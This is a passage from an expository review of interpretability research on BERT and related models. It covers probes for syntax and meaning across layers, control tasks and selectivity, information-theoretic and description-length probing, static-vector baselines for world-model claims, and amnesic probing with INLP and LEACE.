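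BERT-base and BERT-large both scored high on dependency trees, though their scores declined in the upper layers, most clearly in BERT-large. Scores on AMR graphs were lower and stayed about the same across layers. Hou and Sachan cite *Infusing Finetuning with Semantic Dependencies* (2020) as also finding more information about grammar than about meaning. That paper uses a different method, comparing a linear probe on frozen vectors with a full parser that fine-tunes the model.

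Much of BERT's AMR score may come from the words themselves, because static GloVe vectors and ELMo's layer 0 scored almost as well on AMR as BERT did, although they were clearly worse on dependency trees. Skip connections can carry that word information to the top layer, so the AMR line would be flat even if no layer added much. The flat line therefore doesn't show that BERT works on meaning in every layer.

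The comparison may also exaggerate the gap. Each word has its own place in a dependency tree, but a program had to match words to AMR concepts and could make mistakes. The graph vectors also preserved trees better than they preserved AMR graphs. When Hou and Sachan trained networks to recover the links from the graph vectors, the best one scored 0.98 for trees and 0.93 for AMR, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. They also ignored the direction and labels of the links, so "Janet pushed Mary" and "Mary pushed Janet" have the same AMR links, and the score barely reflects who did what to whom.

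### Properties of single words

In *Where meaning lives*, Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026) looked for the layers that best reveal properties of individual words. They trained linear probes to predict 58 measures from each layer of ten models, using a pool of nearly 10,000 English words. The measures, most of them from experiments with people, included how pleasant or concrete a word seems, how strongly it evokes a smell, when people learn it, how quickly they recognise it and how often it is used. Five models were encoders, including BERT-large and RoBERTa-large, and five were left-to-right models with 14 to 32 billion weights.

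Because a word's vector depends on its context, the researchers had to choose which one to use. They tried three methods:

- giving the model the word alone
- putting it in the question "What is the meaning of the word bank?"
- averaging its vectors from 50 ordinary sentences

They scored each probe by selectivity, which is the share of variation it explained in the real ratings minus the share it explained in ratings shuffled among the words.

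The choice of method changed where the information seemed to be. With isolated words, scores rose to sharper peaks in later layers. With either kind of context, the curves were much flatter, and large parts of the network reached 80% to 90% of the best score. Context also raised scores on all 58 measures, by a median of 0.112. The differences between methods were about as large as those between models. A study that uses only isolated words could therefore report a clear location for a property that is almost as easy to read in many other layers.

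The final layer never had the highest selectivity for any measure in any model. In the left-to-right models, fewer than 1% of the best layers were in the last fifth. Tikhomirova and Wulff suspect, as do Liu, Gardner and colleagues, that the final layers specialise in their training task, usually predicting words. This may make other information harder for a linear probe to read, even if none of it is lost. Word prediction can't be the whole reason, though, because two of the encoders, BGE-M3 and Jina-v3, produce vectors for text search. *LMMS Reloaded* (2021), which uses transformers to distinguish word senses, also found that their layers do not become steadily more specialised towards the top.

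Whether the late layers of encoders look weak depends on the score. The last fifth of the layers contained 7% of the best layers by selectivity, which subtracts the score of a probe trained on shuffled ratings. Without that subtraction, it contained 30%, more than the 20% expected if the best layers were spread evenly. A probe trained on shuffled ratings often does worse than always guessing the average, which gives it a negative score. Subtracting a negative score raises selectivity, so a layer can gain from a probe that does especially badly on the shuffled ratings.

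The order of the properties was more stable than their exact location. Frequency and other facts about a word's use tended to appear in earlier layers, and pleasantness, concreteness and social meaning in later ones. With vectors averaged over 50 sentences, the rank correlation between the orders in any two models was above 0.30, and it exceeded 0.70 for some pairs of the same type. However, many of the measures overlap. Common words, for example, are usually familiar and learned young, so the order does not separate 58 independent kinds of information.

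### Removing grammar or meaning from a sentence

Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, studied whole sentences in DeepSeek-V3, a text-generating model with 671 billion weights, thousands of times as many as BERT-base. The results therefore show what can happen in a language model but don't establish what happens in BERT.

The researchers collected about 2,100 sentences of six to ten words that followed 96 grammatical templates, each a sequence of parts of speech. For example, "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush" have the same template but unrelated meanings. Averaging the vectors of many sentences with the same template should cancel out most of their meanings and leave their shared grammar. To isolate meaning, they averaged the vectors of a sentence's translations into six languages.

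They then removed the part of a sentence's vector that points in the same direction as one of these averages. If X is the sentence's vector and S the average, the result is

X − (X·S / |S|²) S.

Suppose the grammar average is S = (1, 1), and two sentences with that template have the vectors (4, 2) and (3, 5). For the first sentence, X·S is 6 and |S|² is 2, so we subtract 3 × (1, 1) and get (1, −1). For the second, we subtract 4 × (1, 1) and get (−1, 1). The original vectors here pointed in similar directions only because of the shared grammar, and the new ones point in opposite directions.

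Simply subtracting S would be a mistake. A sentence at (1, −1) has no component in the direction of S, so the formula leaves it unchanged, but subtraction would move it to (0, −2). Subtracting S from two such sentences would give both a new component in the same direction and make them look more alike than they were.

The researchers measured similarity by comparing nearest neighbours. If one sentence is closest to another in the original set, their counterparts with the same grammar, or their paraphrases, should also be close to each other. A score of 1 means the nearest neighbours match perfectly, and 0 means the two sets are unrelated.

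When the vectors kept the words in order, sentences with the same grammar had a similarity above 0.7 in every layer. Paraphrases had low similarity in the early layers, high similarity in the central ones and lower similarity again at the end. Removing the meaning average left grammatical similarity almost unchanged. Removing the grammar average clearly lowered the similarity of paraphrases, though less than removing the meaning average did. Acevedo and colleagues suggest that a sentence's meaning depends partly on grammatical facts, such as where a noun stands in relation to the verb, while its grammar can remain intact without its meaning.

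Two further tests gave different results from the earlier ones. In one, a linear classifier identified a sentence's template. The other measured how often the correct paraphrase was among the three closest candidates. The scores are percentages from the best layer.

| Removed from the vectors | Correct template | Paraphrase found |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85 | 85 |
| Meaning average | 85 | 66 |
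| Grammar average | 10 | 90 |
| Grammar average of another template | 81 | 85 |

Here, removing grammar made paraphrases slightly easier to find. One likely reason is that the researchers had asked for paraphrases with a different structure from the original, so removing grammar also removed a difference between the two. Scores also rose in two smaller models, from 91 to 92 and from 55 to 64. Different ways of measuring therefore lead to different conclusions about whether meaning depends on grammar in these vectors. The averages together also accounted for at most about 40% of the vectors' squared length in the central layers, so they leave a good deal out.

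Grammar appears early partly because of how the researchers defined it. A word alone usually reveals its part of speech, so a model can represent most of a template before combining any words. Paraphrases use different words and structures, so their similarity in meaning becomes clear only after the model combines the words.

### How far meaning comes later

In *How is BERT surprised?*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2021) tested the order in which grammar and meaning appear across layers, without training a classifier on linguistic labels. For each layer, they fitted a normal distribution to the vectors from 1,000 ordinary sentences. They then measured how much more unusual the vectors were under that distribution when a sentence contained an error.

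In RoBERTa, grammatical errors such as "The cats won't eating the food" stood out from layers 3 and 4. Errors of meaning, such as "The cats won't bake the food", generally did not stand out until layer 9. Errors like "The pilot amazed the airplane" were an exception, standing out early even though their grammar is correct. Sentences that were merely implausible, such as one in which a customer serves a waitress, did not stand out at any layer.

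In BERT, only the grammatical errors made the vectors look unusual by this measure. But when Li and colleagues used BERT's word predictions instead, it rated "eat" as more likely than "bake" and chose correctly in 96% of such pairs. BERT must therefore have the information it needs to reject the other errors.

The evidence that meaning appears in later layers is strongest for meanings that depend on several words together, such as whether two sentences are paraphrases or whether a verb suits its subject, but it comes mainly from DeepSeek-V3 and RoBERTa. In BERT, AMR scores do not rise in later layers, and multilingual BERT's lower layers already help to identify the sense of a verb. Grammar also remains easy to detect in the layers where meaning is clearest, so even in DeepSeek-V3 meaning does not replace grammar. For BERT, the later appearance of meaning is at most a tendency that holds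 for some kinds of meaning, and using a different set of role labels can reverse it.

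## Whether the probe has learned the task by itself

Researchers often train a probe on hundreds of thousands of labelled words, so a high score may partly reflect what the probe learned from those labels. It could learn that "bill" is usually a noun and "paid" a verb, and then tag most words correctly from any vectors that distinguish one word from another. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a way to measure how much a probe can achieve by memorising words.

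### Random labels

Their control task replaces the real part-of-speech tags with random ones. Each word in the vocabulary gets one of 45 tags and keeps it wherever it occurs. "Back" might count as a plural noun in every sentence, and "Janet" as a preposition. These tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can only predict them by recognising each word and memorising its tag. It can still do well on new sentences, because most of their words also occur in the training data.

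Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones. If a linear probe gets 95% of the real tags and 65% of the random tags right, its selectivity is 30 points. A larger probe with a hidden layer that gets 96% and 91% has a selectivity of only 5 points. The larger probe is slightly more accurate on the real tags, but it does almost as well on the random ones, which carry no grammatical information, so its score is weaker evidence that the vectors encode grammar.

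Hewitt and Liang found a similar contrast when they probed ELMo's first contextual layer. They also tested probes that find a word's parent in the dependency tree. In the control task for these probes, each word always attaches to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last.

| Task and probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
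| Part of speech, large hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech, small hidden layer | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Parent word, no hidden layer | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Parent word, large hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

For parts of speech, the large hidden layer added 0.1 points on the real labels and 21.6 on the random ones. For parent words, it added 3.3 points on the real labels, so the simplest probes may miss some information about trees. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a probe during training, was then the usual way to limit a probe's power, but it did little to make the larger probes more selective.

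The larger probe also often mistakenly tagged names ending in "s", such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural names. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the probe combined two clues, that the word is part of a name and that it looks plural, to make a distinction that ELMo had not made.

### How the ranking of layers changed

Selectivity reversed the order of ELMo's two contextual layers for part of speech. These are the results for the linear probe.

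| Vectors | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network on top of layer 0 | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| Layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

Layer 1 had the highest accuracy and layer 2 barely beat an untrained network, but layer 2 was clearly the most selective. Hewitt and Liang's explanation is that a probe can recognise words more easily from layer 1, which is closer to the word vectors, and that knowing the word helps a lot in predicting its part of speech. The reversal was not general, since the probe without a hidden layer was about equally selective on both layers (6.7 and 6.2) when predicting parent words.

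Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, dealt with word identity more directly. They trained one probe on layer 0 alone and another on layer 0 together with the layer under test, so the difference between them measures only what that layer adds. In an ordinary comparison with layer 0, ELMo's layer 1 reduced the uncertainty about a word's part of speech by 0.20 bits and layer 2 by 0.16. When the probe also received layer 0, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20, which cut layer 1's lead by about half.

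A similar result appeared in RoBERTa. Part-of-speech information seemed to fade in the upper layers, but most of what faded was already available at layer 0, and the part that came from context lasted much longer. For names and sentiment, adding layer 0 made no difference. An early peak for part of speech may therefore partly reflect the loss of word identity higher up, which is another reason for caution about the pipeline in BERT.

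Selectivity is also an imperfect measure, because accuracy on random labels depends on the vectors as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that obtains the labels by prompting the language model. The method scored 74.5% on random tags, which made it look like the least selective method, although other tests suggested the opposite. Its accuracy on the random tags fell sharply when the model was randomly initialised. Good vectors make words easier to recognise, which makes random labels easier to memorise. High selectivity also doesn't necessarily mean that the vectors encode the property, since a selective probe may still rely on some other clue that correlates with the real labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, therefore goes too far in treating high selectivity as a sign that the vectors encode the property.

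### The sentence already contains the information

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that researchers should not weaken their probes at all. They define the goal of probing as estimating the mutual information between the labels T and the vectors R:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R),

where H(T) is the average uncertainty about a label before seeing the vector and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. For English parts of speech, H(T) was 3.61 bits, and their best probe on multilingual BERT left 0.23 bits. The vectors must therefore contain at least 3.38 bits of information about the tag. A weaker probe would leave more uncertainty and give a lower, less accurate estimate. On this view there is no difference between a probe that has learned the task and one that has extracted the information. They also see no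 reason to penalise memorisation, since learning a language includes learning its words.

But the same definition leads to an awkward result. The data-processing inequality says that a calculation cannot add information about something outside it. If S is a sentence and B(S) is the set of vectors BERT calculates from it, then

I(T; S) ≥ I(T; B(S)).

Two different sentences will practically never receive exactly the same vectors. In principle, we could therefore work backwards from the vectors to the sentence. That is a calculation too, so

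I(T; B(S)) ≥ I(T; S).

BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about the labels as the bare sentence does. The same is true of any layer, and even of a network with random weights, as long as different sentences get different vectors. A perfect probe would give the same result for all of them, because it would measure how much a sentence determines its labels, which is a fact about English and not about BERT.

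Experiments in the same paper show that real probes are far from perfect. On parts of speech, multilingual BERT did better than fastText, a set of static word vectors, in only five of eleven languages. In Basque, BERT's vectors left 0.36 bits of uncertainty about a word's part of speech, compared with 0.29 for fastText's. BERT's vectors cannot contain less information than fastText's, because they also identify the word, so the information must have been harder to extract with a probe trained on limited data. Niu and colleagues noticed a similar effect in Tenney, Das and Pavlick's results, where giving a probe access to an additional BERT layer sometimes lowered its score.

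BERT did better on dependency labels, where it beat fastText in all eleven languages. Pimentel and colleagues describe the largest gain, in English, as only 12% of the total uncertainty, but fastText had already removed most of that uncertainty. BERT removed more than half of the 1.00 bits of uncertainty that fastText left.

A probe can still measure how easy the information is to extract. Hewitt and colleagues compare BERT's input to an encrypted document, which contains as much information about its topic as the readable version but is useless to someone without the key. They measure usable information, meaning what a particular family of probes, such as all linear classifiers, can extract. BERT's calculations can increase usable information, even though they cannot increase mutual information. I think this is the right answer to the objection, but it only lets researchers claim, for example,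 that part of speech is easier for a linear classifier to read at layer 4 than at layer 0, not that layer 4 contains more information about it.

Using only the simplest possible probe does not work either. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) found that with very simple probes, a code that only identifies each word did better than BERT on part of speech and dependency labels. They recommend testing probes of many sizes on harder tasks. On full dependency parsing in English, BERT scored 0.57 and fastText 0.40, on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards both accuracy and a simple probe.

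The two sides may also agree more in practice than in principle. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) shows that selectivity and the measure from Pimentel and colleagues have very similar errors if both use cross-entropy, the usual training loss. But Hewitt and Liang used accuracy, and in three languages their ranking of probes correlated with the ranking by the other measure at only 0.09 to 0.16. Switching between accuracy and cross-entropy within a single criterion changed the rankings about as much as switching criteria did.

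### Counting the bits

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured ease of extraction in bits. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the vectors for a set of words, but only Alice has the labels. The measure is the number of bits she must send for Bob to recover the labels. If a probe gives the correct label a probability of p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, which is 2 bits for a probability of 0.25, 1 bit for 0.5 and about 0.15 bits for 0.9.

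In the online code, Alice sends the first few labels without a probe. She and Bob then train identical probes on those labels, and she uses the predictions to encode the next batch in fewer bits. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels. The invented example below has 16 words and four possible tags, and compares two sets of vectors. For simplicity, the probe gives every correct tag in a batch the same probability.

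| Words sent | Vectors A: probability of the correct tag | Bits | Vectors B: probability of the correct tag | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 0.25 | 8 | 0.25 | 8 |
| 5 to 8 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.25 | 8 |
| 9 to 16 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 8 |
| Total | | 13.2 | | 24 |

After training on all 16 words, the two probes might be equally accurate on new sentences, but the code is shorter for vectors A because their probe needed fewer examples to reach that accuracy. Voita and Titov also tried a variational code, which includes the bits needed to describe the probe's weights as well as the labels. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites evidence that the online code usually gives much tighter estimates, but in Voita and Titov's experiments the two codes agreed closely.

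They repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech test on ELMo, using a large probe with two hidden layers. Code lengths are in thousands of bits.

| Layer | Accuracy, real | Accuracy, random | Code length, real | Code length, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on random labels than on real ones, but the random labels took 1.7 times as many bits to encode. Accuracy was higher on random labels in eight of the ten probe designs, but their code was never shorter. Layers 1 and 2 had almost the same accuracy, and a different random seed could reverse their order. The code was consistently longer for layer 2, by about 20% here.

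Code length also separated trained networks from untrained ones more clearly than accuracy did. For labelling constituents, ELMo's layer 1 scored 86.4 with a code length of 570,000 bits, while its untrained counterpart scored 77.6 with 1,081,000 bits. On coreference, the untrained network was slightly more accurate than layer 0 (90.7 against 89.9) but needed more bits (65,000 against 60,000), so its apparent gain from context had required a lot of training data.

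The best layer for part of speech depends on the measure. Layer 1 is best by code length and, narrowly, by conditional probing, while layer 2 is best by selectivity. The measures disagree because any clue that makes the real tags easy to learn, including word identity, shortens the code, whereas selectivity subtracts the advantage of recognising words. Code length also depends on the researcher's choices. The variational code depends on which weights the researcher assumes in advance to be likely, as Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues point out, and the online code depends on how the probe learns. Hewitt and Liang, and Voita and Titov, all worked with ELMo, so their figures do not carry over to BERT, but there is no reason to think that probes of BERT are free of the same problems.

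### Static vectors and claims about world models

Random labels cannot show whether ordinary word associations would also supply the information a probe reads. This matters most when researchers claim that a model has built an internal picture of the world. In 2024, Gurnee and Tegmark trained linear probes on Llama-2 to predict where places are and when historical figures died. They described the results as evidence for the basic ingredients of a world model. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) ran the same kind of probe on static vectors for the same names.

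The table gives R² (the share of the variation in the true values that the probe explains) and the median error. GloVe represents a name as the average of its words' vectors. Wikipedia2Vec has one fixed vector for each place or person with a Wikipedia article.

| Vectors | Latitude / longitude, R² | Error (km) | Year of death, R² | Error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 | 0.54 | 175 |
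| Wikipedia2Vec, one per entity | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 | 0.80 | 109 |
| Llama-2, 7 billion weights | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 | 0.82 | 84 |

Places in the same country share a language, institutions and neighbours, so their names occur with similar words. Static vectors can therefore reflect geography without containing a map. Barenholtz found, for example, that the vectors for names of eastern places were closer to those of British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising". *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) explains mathematically how regular patterns in word co-occurrence can produce this kind of geometry in both static vectors and transformers.

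Llama-2 clearly did better on places, but mostly because it put them in the right country. Guessing that each place is at the average location for its country already gives an R² of at least 0.96. Within countries, the correlation between predicted and true latitude was only 0.35 for Llama-2, compared with 0.06 for GloVe. When Barenholtz left a whole continent out of the training data, every set of vectors did worse than guessing the overall average location for every place on that continent. Vectors that encoded a real map should do better on both tests.

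The comparison somewhat favors Wikipedia2Vec. Its vectors are already matched to the right person or place, while Llama-2 has to identify the person or place from the name. The test data also comes from Wikipedia. Barenholtz concludes only that decoding accuracy does not show that language models have world models, not that they lack them.

The same caution applies to inner states. Averaged word vectors identified which of twelve emotions a story conveyed 41% to 51% of the time, compared with about 8% for guessing, although the writer had been told not to name the emotion. But they only weakly distinguished descriptions of pain from descriptions of intense pleasure, while language models did so reliably. Barenholtz's baseline also does not apply to experiments that change a model's internal state and observe its behaviour.

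According to Barenholtz, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) found that BERT predicted the coordinates of cities no better than word2vec did. But static vectors are less useful for recovering sentence structure. In *Beyond Decodability* (2026), a linear probe on fastText vectors identified 63% of parts of speech but explained only 3% of the variation in how deep words were in the parse tree. Static associations are therefore a poor explanation for the trees that the structural probe recovers, and the nonsense-sentence tests with real words support this conclusion.

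### What to require of a probing result

A probing study should at least compare the probe's score on the model with its scores on static vectors and on an untrained copy of the model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain-scanning study that found apparent responses to emotion in a dead fish, shows why beating chance is not enough. A simple probe on a BERT with random weights predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than guessing. Repeating such a test with 20 random networks is enough to show that a result is unlikely to be an accident, without retraining the language model.

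The control task should also match the shortcut the probe is most likely to take, which for part of speech is word identity. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning would help it answer directly. States from early in the reasoning helped more often, so the probes could use position as a shortcut. The control therefore shuffled labels only among states at the same position, and all 50 main probes still beat it.

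I am wary of any ranking of layers that rests on a few tenths of a point, or on one probe and one random seed. A study should report how the score changes with the size of the probe and the amount of training data, or give a code length, which accounts for some of this. If the ranking changes with the measure, as it did for ELMo's layers, the study has not found where the property is.

Even a result that passes these checks does not show that BERT uses the information. Showing this requires erasing or changing the information and testing whether BERT's predictions change.

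## Whether the model uses what the probe finds

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) erased grammatical information from BERT-base's vectors and measured how much worse the model then predicted words. If erasing a property makes no difference, a probe that detects the property has found information that BERT does not need for its predictions, at least at that layer.

### Erasing a property

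The method starts with an ordinary linear probe. To separate nouns from verbs, the probe learns a direction w, and the sign of w·h shows which class it assigns to the vector h. Projection removes the part of h that lies along w:

h′ = h − (w·h / |w|²) w.

Acevedo and colleagues used the same formula to remove averages from sentence vectors, but here the direction comes from a probe. The table shows invented two-dimensional vectors, with w = (2, 1), so |w|² = 5.

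| Word | Vector | w·h | Part removed | New vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bill | (3, 4) | 10 | (4, 2) | (−1, 2) |
| paid | (−3, 1) | −5 | (−2, −1) | (−1, 2) |
| cat | (4, 2) | 10 | (4, 2) | (0, 0) |
| purred | (−2, −1) | −5 | (−2, −1) | (0, 0) |

All four new vectors give w·h′ = 0, so the probe can no longer separate the nouns from the verbs. The vectors for the two words about money still differ from those for the two about cats, so the projection has kept the topic.

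One projection is enough in this example, but in BERT's 768 dimensions, a new probe can usually find another direction that separates the classes. Elazar and colleagues therefore use Iterative Nullspace Projection (INLP), which trains a probe, removes its directions from the representations, and repeats until a new probe does hardly better than always choosing the most common label.

Removing anything from a vector may harm BERT's predictions, so the researchers also removed an equal number of random directions for comparison. The probe's directions might also carry other information correlated with the property, such as a word's position in the sentence. To test for this, they gave the true labels back to the model, retrained the part that predicts words and checked whether its accuracy recovered.

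### What BERT lost

The table shows the results of erasing six properties from the last layer when the word to be predicted is hidden. All scores are percentages.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction before | After random removal | After erasing the property |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 71.2 | 820 | 57.0 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 78.3 | 675 | 57.0 | 24.7 | 6.0 |
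| Part of speech, 12 tags | 84.4 | 240 | 57.0 | 54.6 | 33.3 |
| Type of name | 90.7 | 95 | 57.7 | 56.9 | 48.4 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.5 | 35 | 57.7 | 57.5 | 56.9 |
| End of a phrase | 83.2 | 52 | 57.7 | 57.3 | 56.2 |

Probes identified the 12 parts of speech and the starts of phrases about equally well, but erasing part-of-speech information lowered BERT's prediction accuracy by 24 points, while erasing phrase starts lowered it by less than 1. The two probe scores are not fully comparable, since always guessing the most common label would be right 32% of the time for parts of speech and 59% for phrase starts. Still, the probe clearly found information about phrase starts that the last step of BERT's prediction hardly depended on. The result for dependency labels doesn't support a conclusion either way, because removing that many directions left practically no information in the vectors.

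Elazar and colleagues also tested BERT with the word visible, as it usually is when people use the model. The correlation between probe accuracy and the harm from erasing a property was only 0.085, but with six properties, only a very strong correlation would have stood out from chance. The individual cases are better evidence that a property can be easy to decode without being important. For example, erasing phrase boundaries from the last layer slightly raised word prediction accuracy, from 94.0% to between 94.2% and 94.3%.

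Restoring the 12 parts of speech as labels raised the model's accuracy on hidden words to 66.5%, well above the original 57.0%. This is only weak evidence that the erasure removed only part of speech, because a hidden word's true part of speech makes the word easier to guess and can make up for other damage.

When Elazar and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from BERT's representations, accuracy fell mainly on function words. It dropped from 78% to 4% on conjunctions and from 82% to 17% on determiners such as "the", but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. BERT sometimes put a noun or verb where "and" or "of" belonged. The larger drop for function words makes sense, because knowing that a gap needs a determiner leaves only a few candidates, while knowing that it needs a noun leaves thousands.

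They then erased properties from one layer at a time and let the remaining layers run as usual. With the words visible, erasing parts of speech did the most harm at layer 11, where it lowered the score by 41 points more than random removal did. This seems to contradict the pipeline, which puts parts of speech first, but layer 11 may look important partly because so few layers remain after it to restore what was erased. When Elazar and colleagues erased parts of speech from one of the first seven layers, probes on the layers above lost only 6 to 13 points, compared with 17 to 46 after erasure higher up.

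When the words were hidden, parts of speech mattered most around layer 3 and again at layer 12, although probes could identify them well only in the upper layers. Phrase boundaries mattered most in the middle layers, so BERT may use them there and no longer need them in the final layers.

### Removing too much or too little

INLP removed up to 820 directions from vectors of 768 numbers, so it probably erased much more than grammar. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) presents a more precise method. It proves that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess exactly when every class has the same average vector. In the invented example, the nouns average (3.5, 3) and the verbs (−2.5, 0) before the projection, and both average (−0.5, 1) after it.

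Removing the differences between the class averages is therefore enough, and this takes at most 17 directions for 18 parts of speech. INLP removed 360 directions, and a probe could still do better than guessing. LEACE makes the averages equal with the edit that changes the vectors least, taking into account how the numbers in them vary together. Erasing parts of speech from BERT with LEACE did little harm before layer 8 and the most harm at layer 11, whereas INLP did the most harm at layer 6.

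Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the original experiment for three of the properties. Mean Projection is a simpler method. For each class, it removes the direction from the average of the other classes to that class's average. The table gives BERT's accuracy on hidden words, which was 57.0% before any erasure.

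| What was removed | Dependency label | 45 tags | 12 tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property, by INLP | 17.0 | 13.9 | 33.3 |
| As many random directions | 9.2 | 4.7 | 54.3 |
| Property, by Mean Projection | 44.6 | 34.2 | 48.6 |
| As many random directions | 56.7 | 56.7 | 56.9 |
| Property, by LEACE | 48.2 | 37.6 | 50.4 |
| As many random directions | 56.5 | 56.6 | 56.7 |

With INLP, random removal did more damage than erasing dependency labels or the 45 tags, so those results are not evidence that BERT uses either. With the newer methods, erasing any of the three properties does more damage than random removal, but the effects are much smaller. The loss from erasing the 12 tags falls from 23.7 points with INLP to 8.4 with Mean Projection and 6.6 with LEACE. BERT does seem to use grammatical information to predict words, but the original experiment overstated how much.

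Erasing a property from only one layer may also understate its importance, because later layers can rebuild it. Belrose and colleagues therefore applied LEACE at every layer of several left-to-right models. In LLaMA with 7 billion weights, erasing parts of speech raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while random removal left it at 0.69. A less precise method raised it to 3.24, which would have made parts of speech look far more important.

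Even LEACE removes only what a linear classifier can detect, and BERT's layers are not linear. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) tested how well several methods change one property of BERT's vectors without affecting others. In "the boy with the keys ___ the door", an edit should change the grammatical number of "boy", which decides between "locks" and "lock", but not that of "keys". They checked both nouns with separately trained probes. Methods that changed the target property more thoroughly also changed the other one more, and none was reliable at every layer.

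Methods that replaced singular with plural were more reliable than those that tried to erase number. Replacement also gives a clearer test, because it should make BERT switch from "locks" to "lock" rather than just do worse. *Understanding AI from the Inside* draws a similar distinction between erasing information, which tests the effect of losing it, and replacing it, which tests whether the information is enough to produce the behaviour.

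### Where BERT uses grammatical number

BERT can use many kinds of information to predict a hidden word. In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) chose a task that BERT can't do without the property they erased. In "The boy that holds the keys ___ to the movies", the model has to give "goes" a higher probability than "go". They used INLP to erase grammatical number from either the subject noun or the hidden verb, one layer at a time. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points.

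| Layer | 1 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erased from the noun | 32 | 29 | 22 | 9 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Erased from the hidden verb | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 29 | 33 | 23 |

Removing as many random directions reduced performance by at most 1 point at these layers, so the damage comes from losing information about grammatical number. This information matters at the noun's position in the lower layers and at the verb's position in the upper ones, so it must move from one to the other in between. Lasri and colleagues place most of this transfer between layers 3 and 8.

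At layer 8, erasing either copy had little effect, presumably because BERT could use the other or recover the number from other words. So even if BERT uses a piece of information, erasing it from one place may have no effect.

They also found that BERT stores number in different directions for nouns and verbs. Erasing the noun directions from the hidden verb, or the verb directions from the noun, did little harm. A single probe trained on both classes could read number almost perfectly, even from hidden verbs. But erasing that probe's directions from the hidden verb had little effect on BERT's choice, so the probe had read number from directions that BERT barely used at that position.

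To trace how information gets from the noun to the verb, the researchers blocked attention between words. Blocking it in a single layer had almost no effect. Stopping the verb from attending to the noun over several layers lowered the score by about 10 points, while stopping every word from attending to the noun lowered it by up to 40. Much of the information therefore reaches the verb through other words, and attention heads that link a verb directly to its subject, like those Clark and colleagues found, are only part of the mechanism.

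### Changing attention during training

A trained network may fail after an edit for reasons that have little to do with the property. For example, the network may no longer need a feature that was useful early in training, but other parts of it may have adapted to that feature and may not work properly without it. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* by changing how BERT learned.

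They first trained BERT-base normally from three random starting points and tracked how well its attention heads picked out grammatical links, using the method of Clark and colleagues. This score rose abruptly as the loss on hidden words dropped. Soon afterwards, BERT's accuracy began to rise sharply on BLiMP, a collection of 67 sets of English minimal pairs. The order suggests that the attention pattern helps BERT learn grammar, but something else BERT learned at the time could also have caused both changes.

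The researchers then added a term to the training loss:

L = L_words + λ Σ a(i, j),

where L_words is the usual loss, and a(i, j) is the largest attention weight between two words that a parser has linked. A positive λ penalises attention along grammatical links, and a negative one rewards it. The table shows the results after 100,000 training steps.

| Attention along grammatical links | Loss on hidden words | GLUE | BLiMP |
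|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 1.77 | 74 | 74 |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 59 | 74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 69 | 67 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 74 | 75 |

Suppressing the pattern throughout lowered the BLiMP score by 7 points, to 67%. Chen and colleagues conclude that grammatical ability depends on the pattern. It depends only partly, because 67% is still well above the 50% expected from guessing, so BERT can learn a good deal of grammar in other ways. The penalty also made the model worse at GLUE and at predicting words in general. Linked words are often the most useful context for each other, so blocking attention between them may remove more than grammar.

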